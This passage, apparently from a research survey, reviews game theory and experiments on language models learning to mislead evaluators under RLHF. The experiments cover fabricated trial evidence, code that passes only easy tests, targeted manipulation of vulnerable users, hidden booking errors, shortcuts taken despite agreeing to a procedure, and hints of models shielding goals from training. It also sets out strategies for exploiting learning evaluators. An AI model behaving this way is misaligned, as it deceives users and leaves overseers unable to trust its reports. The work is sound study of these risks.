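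In simulations with biases of 0.1 and 0.2, the agent's language went round in cycles, which Calvano and colleagues compare to an escalator. The best work shared one or more messages throughout. Below a cut-off, the agent kept learning to describe each level of quality with the message for a higher level, and the evaluator kept adjusting. Eventually the agent stopped using the lowest message, which then lost its meaning. The agent then began using it for work of middling quality, and the process continued.

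These cycles were more informative than the best static equilibrium, and both sides did better on average. The agent didn't achieve this by inflating its average grade. An evaluator who knows the current policy gives an average grade equal to the average quality, whatever the agent does, so the agent's expected loss is

$$E[(a-\theta-b)^2] = E[(a-\theta)^2] + b^2$$

where $a$ is the grade and $\theta$ the quality. The first term is the evaluator's own expected loss, and the second is fixed. More informative messages therefore help both sides equally.

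Garrido-Merchán describes the number of intervals in Crawford and Sobel's best equilibrium as a limit that no learning architecture can exceed. This is true of learners that converge, but the simulated agent exceeded the limit because it never did.

A developer who doesn't know whether the agent is biased will find it hard to decide how quickly the agent's experimentation should fade. Letting it fade slowly helps when the agent and evaluator share interests, but it eventually makes a biased agent worse off, and by the equation above the evaluator loses as much.

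Calvano and colleagues show that their theoretical results still hold if the evaluator is also learning, provided that it learns much faster than the agent. For a slower evaluator, they only conjecture that messages would become less informative, and that the cycles might grow more extreme or give way to meaningless messages. The slower evaluator is the most important case for RLHF, because a frozen reward model doesn't adjust at all while the agent is changing.

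When a learning agent's strategy cycles, its behavior depends on which version the developer releases. In one of Garrido-Merchán's examples, two learners play rock-paper-scissors against each other for 20,000 rounds. Their strategies cycle, while the average over all rounds comes close to playing each move a third of the time. A developer normally releases the latest version, which is one point on the cycle rather than the average. A user who learned what "low risk" meant from an earlier version could then misread the new one.

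### Why this is cheap talk and not persuasion

The evaluator in these simulations knows the agent's policy, as in Bayesian persuasion, yet the agent can't learn to persuade. Calvano and colleagues attribute this to what the agent learns when it experiments. If it tries calling an unsound job sound, it learns what grade that claim currently earns, but not what the claim would earn if the evaluator knew that the agent had changed its policy. It also learns about each state separately, so it doesn't account for how calling unsound jobs sound makes the same claim less credible for sound ones.

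In the running example, an agent that learns from one job at a time therefore can't stay at the 60 per cent policy. Lying about an unsound job earns more reward than telling the truth, so training makes lies more common until the evaluator stops approving.

To learn persuasion, the agent would need rewards that reflect how the evaluator responds to a whole policy. A developer could supply these unintentionally by training several versions of a model, giving graders enough experience with each to learn its habits, and keeping the one with the highest approval rate. Selecting among whole versions would provide the commitment that learning from individual jobs lacks. A version that reports slightly fewer than 3/7 of its unsound jobs as sound would get almost 60 per cent of its jobs approved, compared with 30 per cent for an honest version and none for a version that calls every job sound.

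### When both sides learn

In *Cheap Talking Algorithms*, Condorelli and Furlan (2023) simulated an evaluator that was also a Q-learner. They used six quality levels, six messages and eleven possible grades, and ran 1,000 simulations for each bias from 0 to 0.5.

Here the players did settle, nearly always close to an equilibrium, and their messages were less informative when the bias was larger. For biases between about 0.1 and 0.3, they reached either the most informative equilibrium or the next best one. With smaller biases they did less well than they could have. Exact reporting is an equilibrium in this version of the game for biases up to about 0.1, but the players adopted it only when the bias was almost zero. More experimentation brought them closer to the best equilibrium.

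This seems to contradict the proof that a biased agent never settles, but the results probably differ because the evaluators treat unused messages differently. Calvano and colleagues' evaluator is better informed and immediately assigns an unused message the average grade, which gives the agent a reason to use it, so the language keeps changing. Condorelli and Furlan's evaluator had to learn from experience. They report that the responses it learned to redundant messages gave the agent no reason to send them, so the language stayed stable.

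In one variation, where low quality was more common than high, the evaluator did worse than if it had ignored the agent's messages, and the agent did better. An evaluator that plays optimally can't do worse than it would by ignoring the messages, so this one must have been making systematic mistakes. Condorelli and Furlan have no convincing explanation, though they suspect that ties between equally good grades are involved. This is a single result from a small simulation, but it shows that learning on both sides doesn't always protect the evaluator.

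### When the evaluator is the learner

*Generalized Principal-Agent Problem with a Learning Agent* (Lin and Chen, 2024) reverses the roles, so the "learning agent" in the title is the evaluator. In each of $T$ rounds, the evaluator decides from past experience how to respond to each message. The agent then chooses a signalling policy, which the evaluator doesn't see. The agent isn't bound to any policy, but it can plan across all the rounds.

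The results depend on the evaluator's *regret*, which is how much better it would have done, looking back, with the best fixed response to each message. Many standard learning algorithms make the average regret per round shrink towards zero. Let $U^*$ be the most the agent could earn with commitment, which is 0.6 in the running example. Under mild conditions, the agent can earn an average of at least

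$$U^* - O\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{\text{Reg}(T)}{T}}\right)$$

where $\text{Reg}(T)$ is a limit on the evaluator's total regret and $O(\cdot)$ means "at most a constant times". An agent that can only talk gets nothing approved by a reasoning evaluator, but it can get close to 60 per cent from a learning one.

The agent only has to keep to one policy. The evaluator can't see the policy, but gradually learns from results how reliable each message is. The exact 60 per cent policy would be risky, since it leaves the evaluator indifferent between approving and rejecting after a pass. Chen and Lin (2023) solve this in *Persuading a Behavioral Agent*, an earlier draft of the same work, by making the policy slightly more honest. If the agent passes 40 per cent of unsound jobs instead of 3/7, approving after a pass is right 52 per cent of the time. An evaluator with low enough regret will then mostly approve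 after a pass, so the agent gets almost 58 per cent of its jobs approved.

This requires patience, which Calvano and colleagues' agent lacks. A patient agent could win more approvals on any given day by lying more often, but it holds back because the evaluator would eventually notice.

An agent might also try earning trust and then exploiting it. Suppose the evaluator approves jobs the agent calls sound as long as at least half of the jobs it has called sound so far really were. The agent is honest about its first 400 jobs and gets the 120 sound ones approved. It then calls all of the next 300 sound, although only 90 are. The evaluator approves them all, and by the end only half of the jobs the agent has called sound were sound. That makes 420 approvals in 700 jobs, or 60 per cent. The agent can't do better with a pass-or-fail grade. If the evaluator approved many more unsound jobs than sound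 ones, it would have done better by always rejecting, so its regret would be high.

With three or more possible responses, low regret no longer protects the evaluator. The following example adapts one of Lin and Chen's. Half of all jobs are sound, and the evaluator can approve a job, reject it or refer it to a specialist. Approving earns the evaluator 1 for a sound job and −1 for an unsound one. Rejecting earns 0.01 for an unsound job and −1 for a sound one, and referring earns 0. The agent earns 2 when the evaluator refers a sound job, loses 2 when it refers an unsound one, and otherwise earns nothing. With commitment, the agent could average at most 0, because an evaluator who thought a job more likely sound than not would approve it rather than refer it.

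For the first half of the rounds, the agent sends message 1 for unsound jobs and message 2 for sound ones. Then it swaps them. The evaluator soon stops rejecting after message 1, because the small rewards it earned by rejecting are quickly offset. But approving after message 1 still has a poor record, so the evaluator refers these jobs, all of which are now sound. It keeps approving after message 2, which doesn't reduce the agent's reward. The agent averages about 0.5 per round.

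The evaluator is vulnerable because it chooses whatever has worked best on average over the whole history. Lin and Chen call learners that do this *mean-based*, a class that includes widely used algorithms such as multiplicative weights and EXP-3. A reward model fitted to every comparison since the start of training might have a similar weakness, because old comparisons can outweigh recent ones.

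The remedy is an evaluator with low *swap regret*. This evaluator also asks, for each message and each response it gave, whether it should have given a different response on those occasions. Every job it referred after message 1 in the second half was sound, so it would have noticed that it should have approved them. Against such an evaluator, the agent's average is at most

$$U^* + O\!\left(\frac{\text{SReg}(T)}{T}\right)$$

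where $\text{SReg}(T)$ limits the total swap regret. This holds even if the agent knows the evaluator's algorithm and keeps changing its policy. Suitable algorithms exist, with swap regret that grows only as $\sqrt{T}$, so 100 times as many rounds cut the possible extra gain to about a tenth.

The limit is weaker when faults are rare. Its constant contains the factor $1 + 2/p_0$, where $p_0$ is the probability of the least likely state. That factor is about 8 in the running example and 201 if only one job in a hundred is faulty. The limit can also fail if the evaluator has private information, such as test results that the agent hasn't seen. It also requires the evaluator to get enough feedback to learn from its mistakes, and people who grade AI systems often don't get that much.

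### What changes with large models

The agents in these simulations used a table with a separate entry for each situation. A language model has no such table, so training it on one answer changes its answers to many other questions. Rewarding it for overstating the safety of one repair might therefore lead it to overstate other things, including some that graders can check, and penalizing it for one exposed lie might make it more honest elsewhere. Neither effect could occur in the simulations, because each table entry changed independently.

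The simulations also ran long enough to fill the agents' tables. Calvano and colleagues' simulations with shared interests ran for 100 million rounds to learn messages for 21 quality levels. InstructGPT's reinforcement learning used 31,000 prompts, each with a vast number of possible answers. A language model encounters most situations rarely or never, so its behaviour depends much more on the model it started from, and the penalty for moving away from that model strengthens this dependence. The model may never try a deceptive strategy that would earn a high reward.

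In both simulations, the agent knows exactly how good its work is, and its payoff depends only on that quality and the grade. A coding agent often doesn't know whether its repair is sound, so it may learn which claims earn approval without learning which are false. The simulated bias is also mild compared with that of an agent that simply wants the highest grade. In Condorelli and Furlan's game, meaningless messages were the only equilibrium when the bias was above about 0.3.

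Each message in these games is one symbol from a short list, with no meaning until the players give it one. A language model, by contrast, starts with English, and graders tend to take its words at face value. Calvano and colleagues tried versions of their model in which some evaluators interpreted messages literally, or the agent received a small penalty for using a message in an unnatural way. The agent then learned to use messages with their natural meanings, but the patterns were otherwise the same, so familiar words alone may not stop the exaggeration.

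## Experiments with trained language models

Unlike the agents in those simulations, language models start with enough information about courtrooms, shops and software to invent plausible evidence. Several research groups have trained language models using an evaluator's belief, or a proxy for it, as the reward, and checked how this affected the truth of the models' claims.

### Rewarding a model for moving a juror

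In the Old Bailey experiment described earlier, Wei and colleagues rewarded a model acting as prosecutor for raising a juror's stated belief in guilt. The 1,221 cases come from trials held between 1674 and 1913. Each case has a fixed list of evidence that the prosecutor sees and the juror doesn't. The models trained on 1,121 cases and were tested on the other 100. The prosecutor makes three arguments per trial, and after each one the juror reports a probability of guilt. A neutral juror starts at 0.5, while a stubborn one starts at 0.1 and demands overwhelming proof.

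The earlier figures came from the smaller model, Qwen3-4B, after 100 training steps with the stubborn juror. The rise in belief it produced grew from 0.49 to 0.86, and its fabrications grew from about one per trial to more than six. For the larger model, Qwen3-8B, the rise in belief grew from 0.37 to 0.86, and fabrications more than quadrupled. A model trained against the stubborn juror fabricated something in nearly every trial, compared with 73 per cent of trials for a model trained against the neutral juror.

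In one case, two men were accused of stealing a sailor's bag of clothes. After the first argument, the juror put the probability of guilt at 0.45 and noted the lack of an eyewitness or confession. The trained prosecutor then cited a handwritten confession and a surveillance video from a public house. Neither was in the evidence, and surveillance video did not exist at the time of the trial, which took place before 1914.

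The juror had reason to believe all this, because it had been told that the prosecutor might reveal only part of the evidence but that whatever it revealed was true. The juror was therefore treating the exchange as a disclosure game, while the prosecutor could forge as much evidence as it liked. The prosecutor was told to be honest, but its reward didn't depend on honesty. So the experiment tests the second source of gain, an evaluator who is wrong about how the agent behaves. It doesn't show how a juror who expected lies would have fared.

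The juror in these trials was another language model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, not a person. The same model also counted the fabrications, but for that task it was given the full list of evidence and asked to look for invented claims. Human annotators reviewed its verdicts on 30 trials and agreed with 95 per cent of them. So the juror missed the fabrications mainly because it couldn't see the record and had been told to trust the prosecutor, and less because it lacked the ability to spot them.

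Wei and colleagues distinguish inventing evidence from distorting existing evidence, and both increased. The models also began telling the juror outright what probability to hold. Wei and colleagues don't count withholding, since choosing what to reveal is the prosecutor's job, and they list framing as a legitimate tactic. The experiment therefore provides evidence about fabrication but almost none about withholding or framing.

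To find out why training favoured these tactics, Wei and colleagues analysed 8,800 trials, adjusting for differences between cases, models and prompts. Distortion, invention and dictating the juror's belief were among the tactics most strongly associated with a high final belief, but some legitimate tactics, such as logical argument, were also positively associated with it. The reward didn't distinguish honest persuasion from dishonest, so training could settle on whichever effective tactics were easiest to find.

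### What reduced the fabrications

Wei and colleagues first tried instructing the prosecutor with a list of 31 permitted tactics and 11 forbidden ones. In some versions they also trained it beforehand to imitate 614 arguments that used no forbidden tactics, written either by the model itself or by OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini. Later they subtracted 0.3 from the reward for each forbidden tactic that the auditing model found.

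| Intervention | When measured | Fall in forbidden tactics per trial, Qwen3-4B | Fall, Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of tactics | Before persuasion training | 6.2% | 13.8% |
| List, and imitation of its own clean arguments | Before persuasion training | 19.2% | 27.2% |
| List, and imitation of GPT-5.4-mini | Before persuasion training | 45.1% | 16.4% |
| List and penalty | After 200 steps | 56.7% | 55.3% |
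| List, imitation of GPT-5.4-mini, and penalty | After 200 steps | 72.1% | 60.5% |

The improvements in the first three rows faded once training rewarded belief alone, although models that had imitated GPT-5.4-mini stayed somewhat better than the others. In one trial, the prosecutor wrote in its reasoning that it would avoid false claims, then relied on a nonexistent letter in its argument.

The penalty held up better because it changed what training rewarded, but the models ended up less persuasive than those trained on belief alone. Training on belief alone increased the average rise in the juror's belief by about 76 per cent for the smaller model and 132 per cent for the larger. With the list and the penalty, the increases were 27 and 26 per cent. Starting from GPT-5.4-mini's arguments raised them to 31 and 48.5 per cent.

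The penalty worked better against coercive tactics than against distortion and invention, perhaps partly because the auditor marked each tactic only as present or absent. The first invented claim in a trial drew a penalty of 0.3, and further invented claims added nothing to it. A penalty for each claim would have continued to discourage invention after the first claim, though Wei and colleagues did not test one.

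The measured improvement is also open to doubt, because the same auditor imposed the penalty and judged whether it had worked. If the models had learned to get past that auditor, the figures would look just as good. The human check is some reassurance because it included trials from penalised models, but it covered only 30 trials in total. Models have learned to evade monitors in other experiments, but this auditor should be harder to evade because, unlike those monitors, it could compare every claim with the complete evidence.

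### Persuasion that is meant to be honest

Wei and colleagues built on work by Cheng and You (2025), who took a more favourable view of persuasion. In *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, Cheng and You wanted to train models in the kind of persuasion Kamenica and Gentzkow describe, where the sender gains by choosing what to reveal and never has to lie. One model argues for a claim taken from a collection of debates, and another gives its opinion of the claim on a seven-point scale. The first model is rewarded according to how far that opinion moves towards its side.

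The strongest untrained persuader, DeepSeek-R1, moved the listener by 0.23 points with one message and by 1.27 over three rounds. Cheng and You then trained a much smaller model, Llama-3.2-3B. Its average gain over three rounds rose from 0.21 to 0.38, close to the 0.44 that the far larger Llama-3.3-70B achieved without this training. The trained model also improved with listeners it had not trained against.

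The set-up differs from Bayesian persuasion more than the name suggests. In the theory, the receiver knows the sender's policy. Here, training changes the sender while the listener's parameters stay fixed, and nobody tells the listener about the change. The sender also writes its message after learning the state, which makes this closer to cheap talk. If the listener's answers tracked its beliefs and it understood that the sender always gains from a higher score, its answers would not shift in the sender's favour on average. The answers did shift that way, by an amount that depended heavily on the listener model. A single message from DeepSeek-R1 moved Mistral-7B by 1.48 points and Llama-3.1-8B by only 0.23.

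Cheng and You describe this as influence without deception, but the reward doesn't depend on whether the sender's statements are true. They used a language model to classify the messages and found that the most common appeals were to evidence, credibility and impact, but these categories don't separate real evidence from invented evidence. They also report that larger models' messages became less alike over successive rounds, which they interpret as adaptive disclosure. It could equally mean that larger models have more to say. The training made a small model more persuasive, but they did not measure whether it withheld, framed or fabricated information.

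The listeners were again models. Forty-five people took part, but only to judge whether a listener's changes of mind were reasonable.

### Measuring the damage to the listener's beliefs

Counting false statements misses an agent that misleads with true ones. Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue from Language Models with Multi-Turn RL*, propose measuring how much further from the truth the listener ends up. If $\phi$ lists the true facts as zeros and ones, and $b_0$ and $b_n$ are the listener's beliefs about them before and after the speaker's $n$ statements, the measure is

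$$\frac{1}{n}\Big(\lVert \phi - b_n \rVert_1 - \lVert \phi - b_0 \rVert_1\Big)$$

where the bars mean adding up the gaps over all the facts. Suppose a seller is showing a small house without a garage, and the buyer starts with a belief of 0.5 on both points. If the seller calls the house spacious and the buyer's belief that it is large rises to 0.9, the total gap grows by 0.4. If the seller never mentions the garage and the buyer's belief about it doesn't move, the gap there stays the same.

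The measure counts withholding information as deception only when the listener draws a wrong conclusion from it, and it counts a misleading true remark as much as a lie that has the same effect. This makes it useful for judging harm, but it cannot separate framing from fabrication. It matches people's judgement fairly well. Twenty annotators rated 60 conversations for deception, and their ratings had a correlation of 0.79 with the measure, compared with 0.61 for a count of false statements.

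Abdulhai and colleagues tested eight models in four tasks: selling a house, giving nutrition advice, raising money for charity and bargaining. Nobody told the models to deceive, but about 26 per cent of their turns were deceptive. Models with instruction training, which includes RLHF, did not consistently mislead less than the versions without it. In the nutrition task, Llama-3.1-8B had a misleading score of 0.44 without instruction training and 0.13 with it, but in the house task the score for Llama-3.1-70B was 0.20 without it and 0.67 with it. Comparing finished models can't isolate the effect of human feedback, but the pattern fits an incentive that depends on the task, because misleading a buyer helps to sell a house while misleading a patient about protein achieves very little.

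They then used the measure as a training signal in the house task.

| Model | Success at the task | Damage to the listener's beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B with ordinary instruction training | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| Imitation of filtered conversations | 0.52 | 0.25 |
| Reinforcement learning to minimise the damage | 0.40 | 0.11 |

Reinforcement learning reduced the damage by 77.6 per cent. Abdulhai and colleagues say this came without a significant sacrifice in performance. That seems generous, since task success fell by about a quarter. Imitation of filtered conversations halved the damage with almost no loss in performance. Asking a model to be truthful was less reliable. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model given that instruction scored 0.75, the worst result in the comparison.

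The listener in these experiments was a model, and computing the training signal requires someone who already knows the truth. The truth is easy to know when the experimenter has written down the five features of the house, but much harder to know for a software repair, because the evaluator was supposed to establish it.

### What happened with human graders

The clearest evidence that RLHF can mislead real people comes from *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), in which models answered questions about long passages and wrote short programs. Thirty-five people with experience of reading and question-answering had three minutes to decide whether an answer was right. Ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to judge each program and could run their own tests. The graders didn't know whether the answers and programs came from the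 model before or after RLHF.

| Task and training reward | Rise in human approval, in percentage points | Wrong answers approved before RLHF | Wrong answers approved after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model fitted to judgements on this task | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, reward model fitted to general chat preferences | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests as the reward | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

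Approval rose in every case while correctness barely changed. The graders put no less effort into checking the trained model's work. They used the full three minutes on the questions both before and after RLHF, and they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them.

The programming result is a clear example of signal jamming. In a pilot study, the students wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so Wen and colleagues used the two easiest official tests as the reward. After training, the model wrote programs that passed simple tests and failed hard ones. The programs also had fewer helper functions and were harder to read, which pushed the students towards relying on tests. One of these programs passed all of its grader's tests but only 26.8 per cent of the official ones. The original model's attempt at the same problem passed 58.3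 per cent of the official tests, but its mistake was easy to find.

On the question task, the trained model cherry-picked passages, invented statistics and argued more consistently for wrong answers. Wen and colleagues describe these tactics but don't count them, so it is unknown how much of the damage each one caused. The original model also fabricated evidence, which was sometimes irrelevant or nonsensical. Training seems to have made the fabrications more convincing.

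A control experiment linked the effect to the reward. When Wen and colleagues rewarded the models for answers that were actually correct, accuracy rose and the wrong answers misled people far less often. The researchers also tried to detect the misleading programs from the model's internal activations. A similar method had worked almost perfectly on a model deliberately trained to write flawed code, but here it did little better than guessing.

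No later experiment covered here repeats this design with a current model and human graders. The models tested had about seven billion parameters, and today's are far more capable at both tasks. Today's models should give fewer wrong answers, but the remaining ones may be harder for a person to catch.

### Finding the users who can be swayed

Users usually reveal more about themselves to a model than paid graders do, and companies can train on users' thumbs-up ratings for free. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) simulated training on user feedback, with language models as the users. They repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on conversations that these simulated users had rated highly or poorly.

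In a ticket-booking task, Williams and colleagues separately tracked several ways a model can influence a user's beliefs. The user asks the model to book a ticket, but the booking tool returns an error that the user can't see. Users rated the model badly if it mentioned the error, so it learned not to. Sometimes it claimed that the booking had gone through (fabrication) or carried on as though nothing had happened (withholding). It also learned to cast doubt on the trip, for instance by asking whether the user really wanted to visit New York in such weather. Hiding the error improves the immediate rating because the user doesn't know that the model hides errors. If users rated the model after the outcome, as in the hindsight feedback discussed earlier, they would discover a false booking.

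In another task, users described a harmful urge, such as taking drugs again. Williams and colleagues made most users reward good advice and a few reward encouragement to act on the urge. Even when only 2 per cent of users rewarded encouragement, the model learned to encourage those users and give the rest good advice. This earned approval from both groups, whereas encouraging everyone would have lost the approval of the other 98 per cent. The model told the groups apart using cues in the users' background descriptions, which didn't have to state outright that a user was gullible.

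Targeting also makes the problem hard to detect. When 2 per cent of users were open to manipulation, the trained model's scores on standard tests for flattery and toxic language were indistinguishable from the original's. Adding general safety examples, up to 75 per cent of the training data, hardly reduced the harmful behaviour but improved the test scores, so a developer who relied on the tests would have wrongly concluded that the remedy had worked.

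Filtering the training data helped more. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, removed conversations it classified as harmful before they were used for training. In the booking task, this stopped the lies about successful bookings, but the trained model instead talked more users out of booking, which the filter was less likely to catch. A similar shift happens when a developer penalises whatever a monitor flags.

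The main weakness of the study is its simulated users. Williams and colleagues accept that some of the simulated feedback is unrealistic, but argue that the result requires only a small minority of real users to behave this way. They found similar behaviour in Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters.

### Errors, over-optimisation and strategy

Much of this behaviour can be explained without any plan to mislead anyone. Wen and colleagues' programming model earned its reward by passing two easy tests, and such a reward selects for programs that pass easy tests and fail hard ones. The model didn't need any idea of what a student would believe. The surveillance video is also weak evidence of strategic thinking, because a careful liar would not have placed one in a pub before 1914.

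Wei and colleagues looked for errors directly by testing whether the models recognised their own fabrications, as described earlier. Later versions of the model were worse at recognising any given fabrication, but claims invented late in training were easier to recognise as false, so the fabrications had become cruder. All versions did worse when the judge interrupted the trial to demand a truthful answer for the record than when the question came outside the trial.

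This supports the view that some fabrications are honest mistakes that the model would make even with nothing to gain. The result from inside the trial is harder to interpret. Wei and colleagues attribute the extra errors to pressure, but they could also be deliberate, because a prosecutor has a reason to tell the judge that a false claim is true.

To teach the model to recognise fabrications, Wei and colleagues added a second training objective, labelling claims as true or false. The model's labels became almost perfectly accurate, but it used nearly as many forbidden tactics as before, which suggests that errors were not the whole explanation. The essay *training agents on the aftermath of their actions* draws a distinction that fits this result, between a model's knowledge of what an action would cause and how much that knowledge affects what the model does. Training on the juror's belief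 gave the model no incentive to use its knowledge of which claims were true.

A model's actions can also differ from its words because a shortcut is convenient. Shin (2026), in *The Compliance Gap*, asked Claude Sonnet 4, a model from 2025, to open a set of files one at a time. It agreed in all ten sessions but used a shortcut each time. Across the study, removing the tools that made the shortcut possible raised compliance from zero to about 75 per cent. Nine people who read only the models' text couldn't pick out any of the 15 sessions in which the model had followed the procedure. Shin argues that training on text alone makes such gaps inevitable, but the main comparisons are between models that were already trained, so they can't establish the cause.

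The targeting that Williams and colleagues found is harder to explain as error. The same trained model gave good advice to some users and harmful encouragement to others, when the users differed only in how their character was described. This behavior comes close to passing the test for intention mentioned earlier, which is to change how the system's actions affect a person and see whether the system adapts. But a model could behave this way by associating certain descriptions with certain replies, without predicting what the user would think.

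Williams and colleagues also let the model write private reasoning before it answered, which it had not done during training. The reasoning almost always justified the harmful reply as good for the user, misreading the conversation if necessary. It quite often showed a willingness to manipulate or deceive the user, supposedly for the user's own benefit, and only rarely gave a harmful motive without that excuse. Williams and colleagues call this motivated reasoning but don't treat it as a reliable account of why the model acted, since a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its answer.

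Wei and colleagues' prosecutor reasoned more explicitly about its evaluator. Before producing the false confession, it noted what the juror had said was missing and wrote that it now had to supply direct evidence of the theft. Under Carroll and colleagues' definition, reasoning about how an action serves an objective counts towards intention. But the prosecutor's reasoning also treated the confession as a real discovery, so the confession may reflect both a plan to persuade and a mistake about the facts.

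Models sometimes reason about their training. According to *training agents on the aftermath of their actions*, there is evidence that they sometimes choose their behaviour for its effect on later versions of the model, which they sometimes describe as future versions of themselves. An agent that did this might give a grader a false report even when the truth would earn the same reward, for instance if it expected the false report to protect its goals from further training.

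A model's reasoning about its grader can also be wrong. OpenAI describes models that may correctly recognise an alignment test but conclude that it rewards following every instruction, when the right response is to refuse a dangerous one. In some scenarios, this reasoning became so elaborate by the end of training that the researchers struggled to tell whether the model thought it was being tested.
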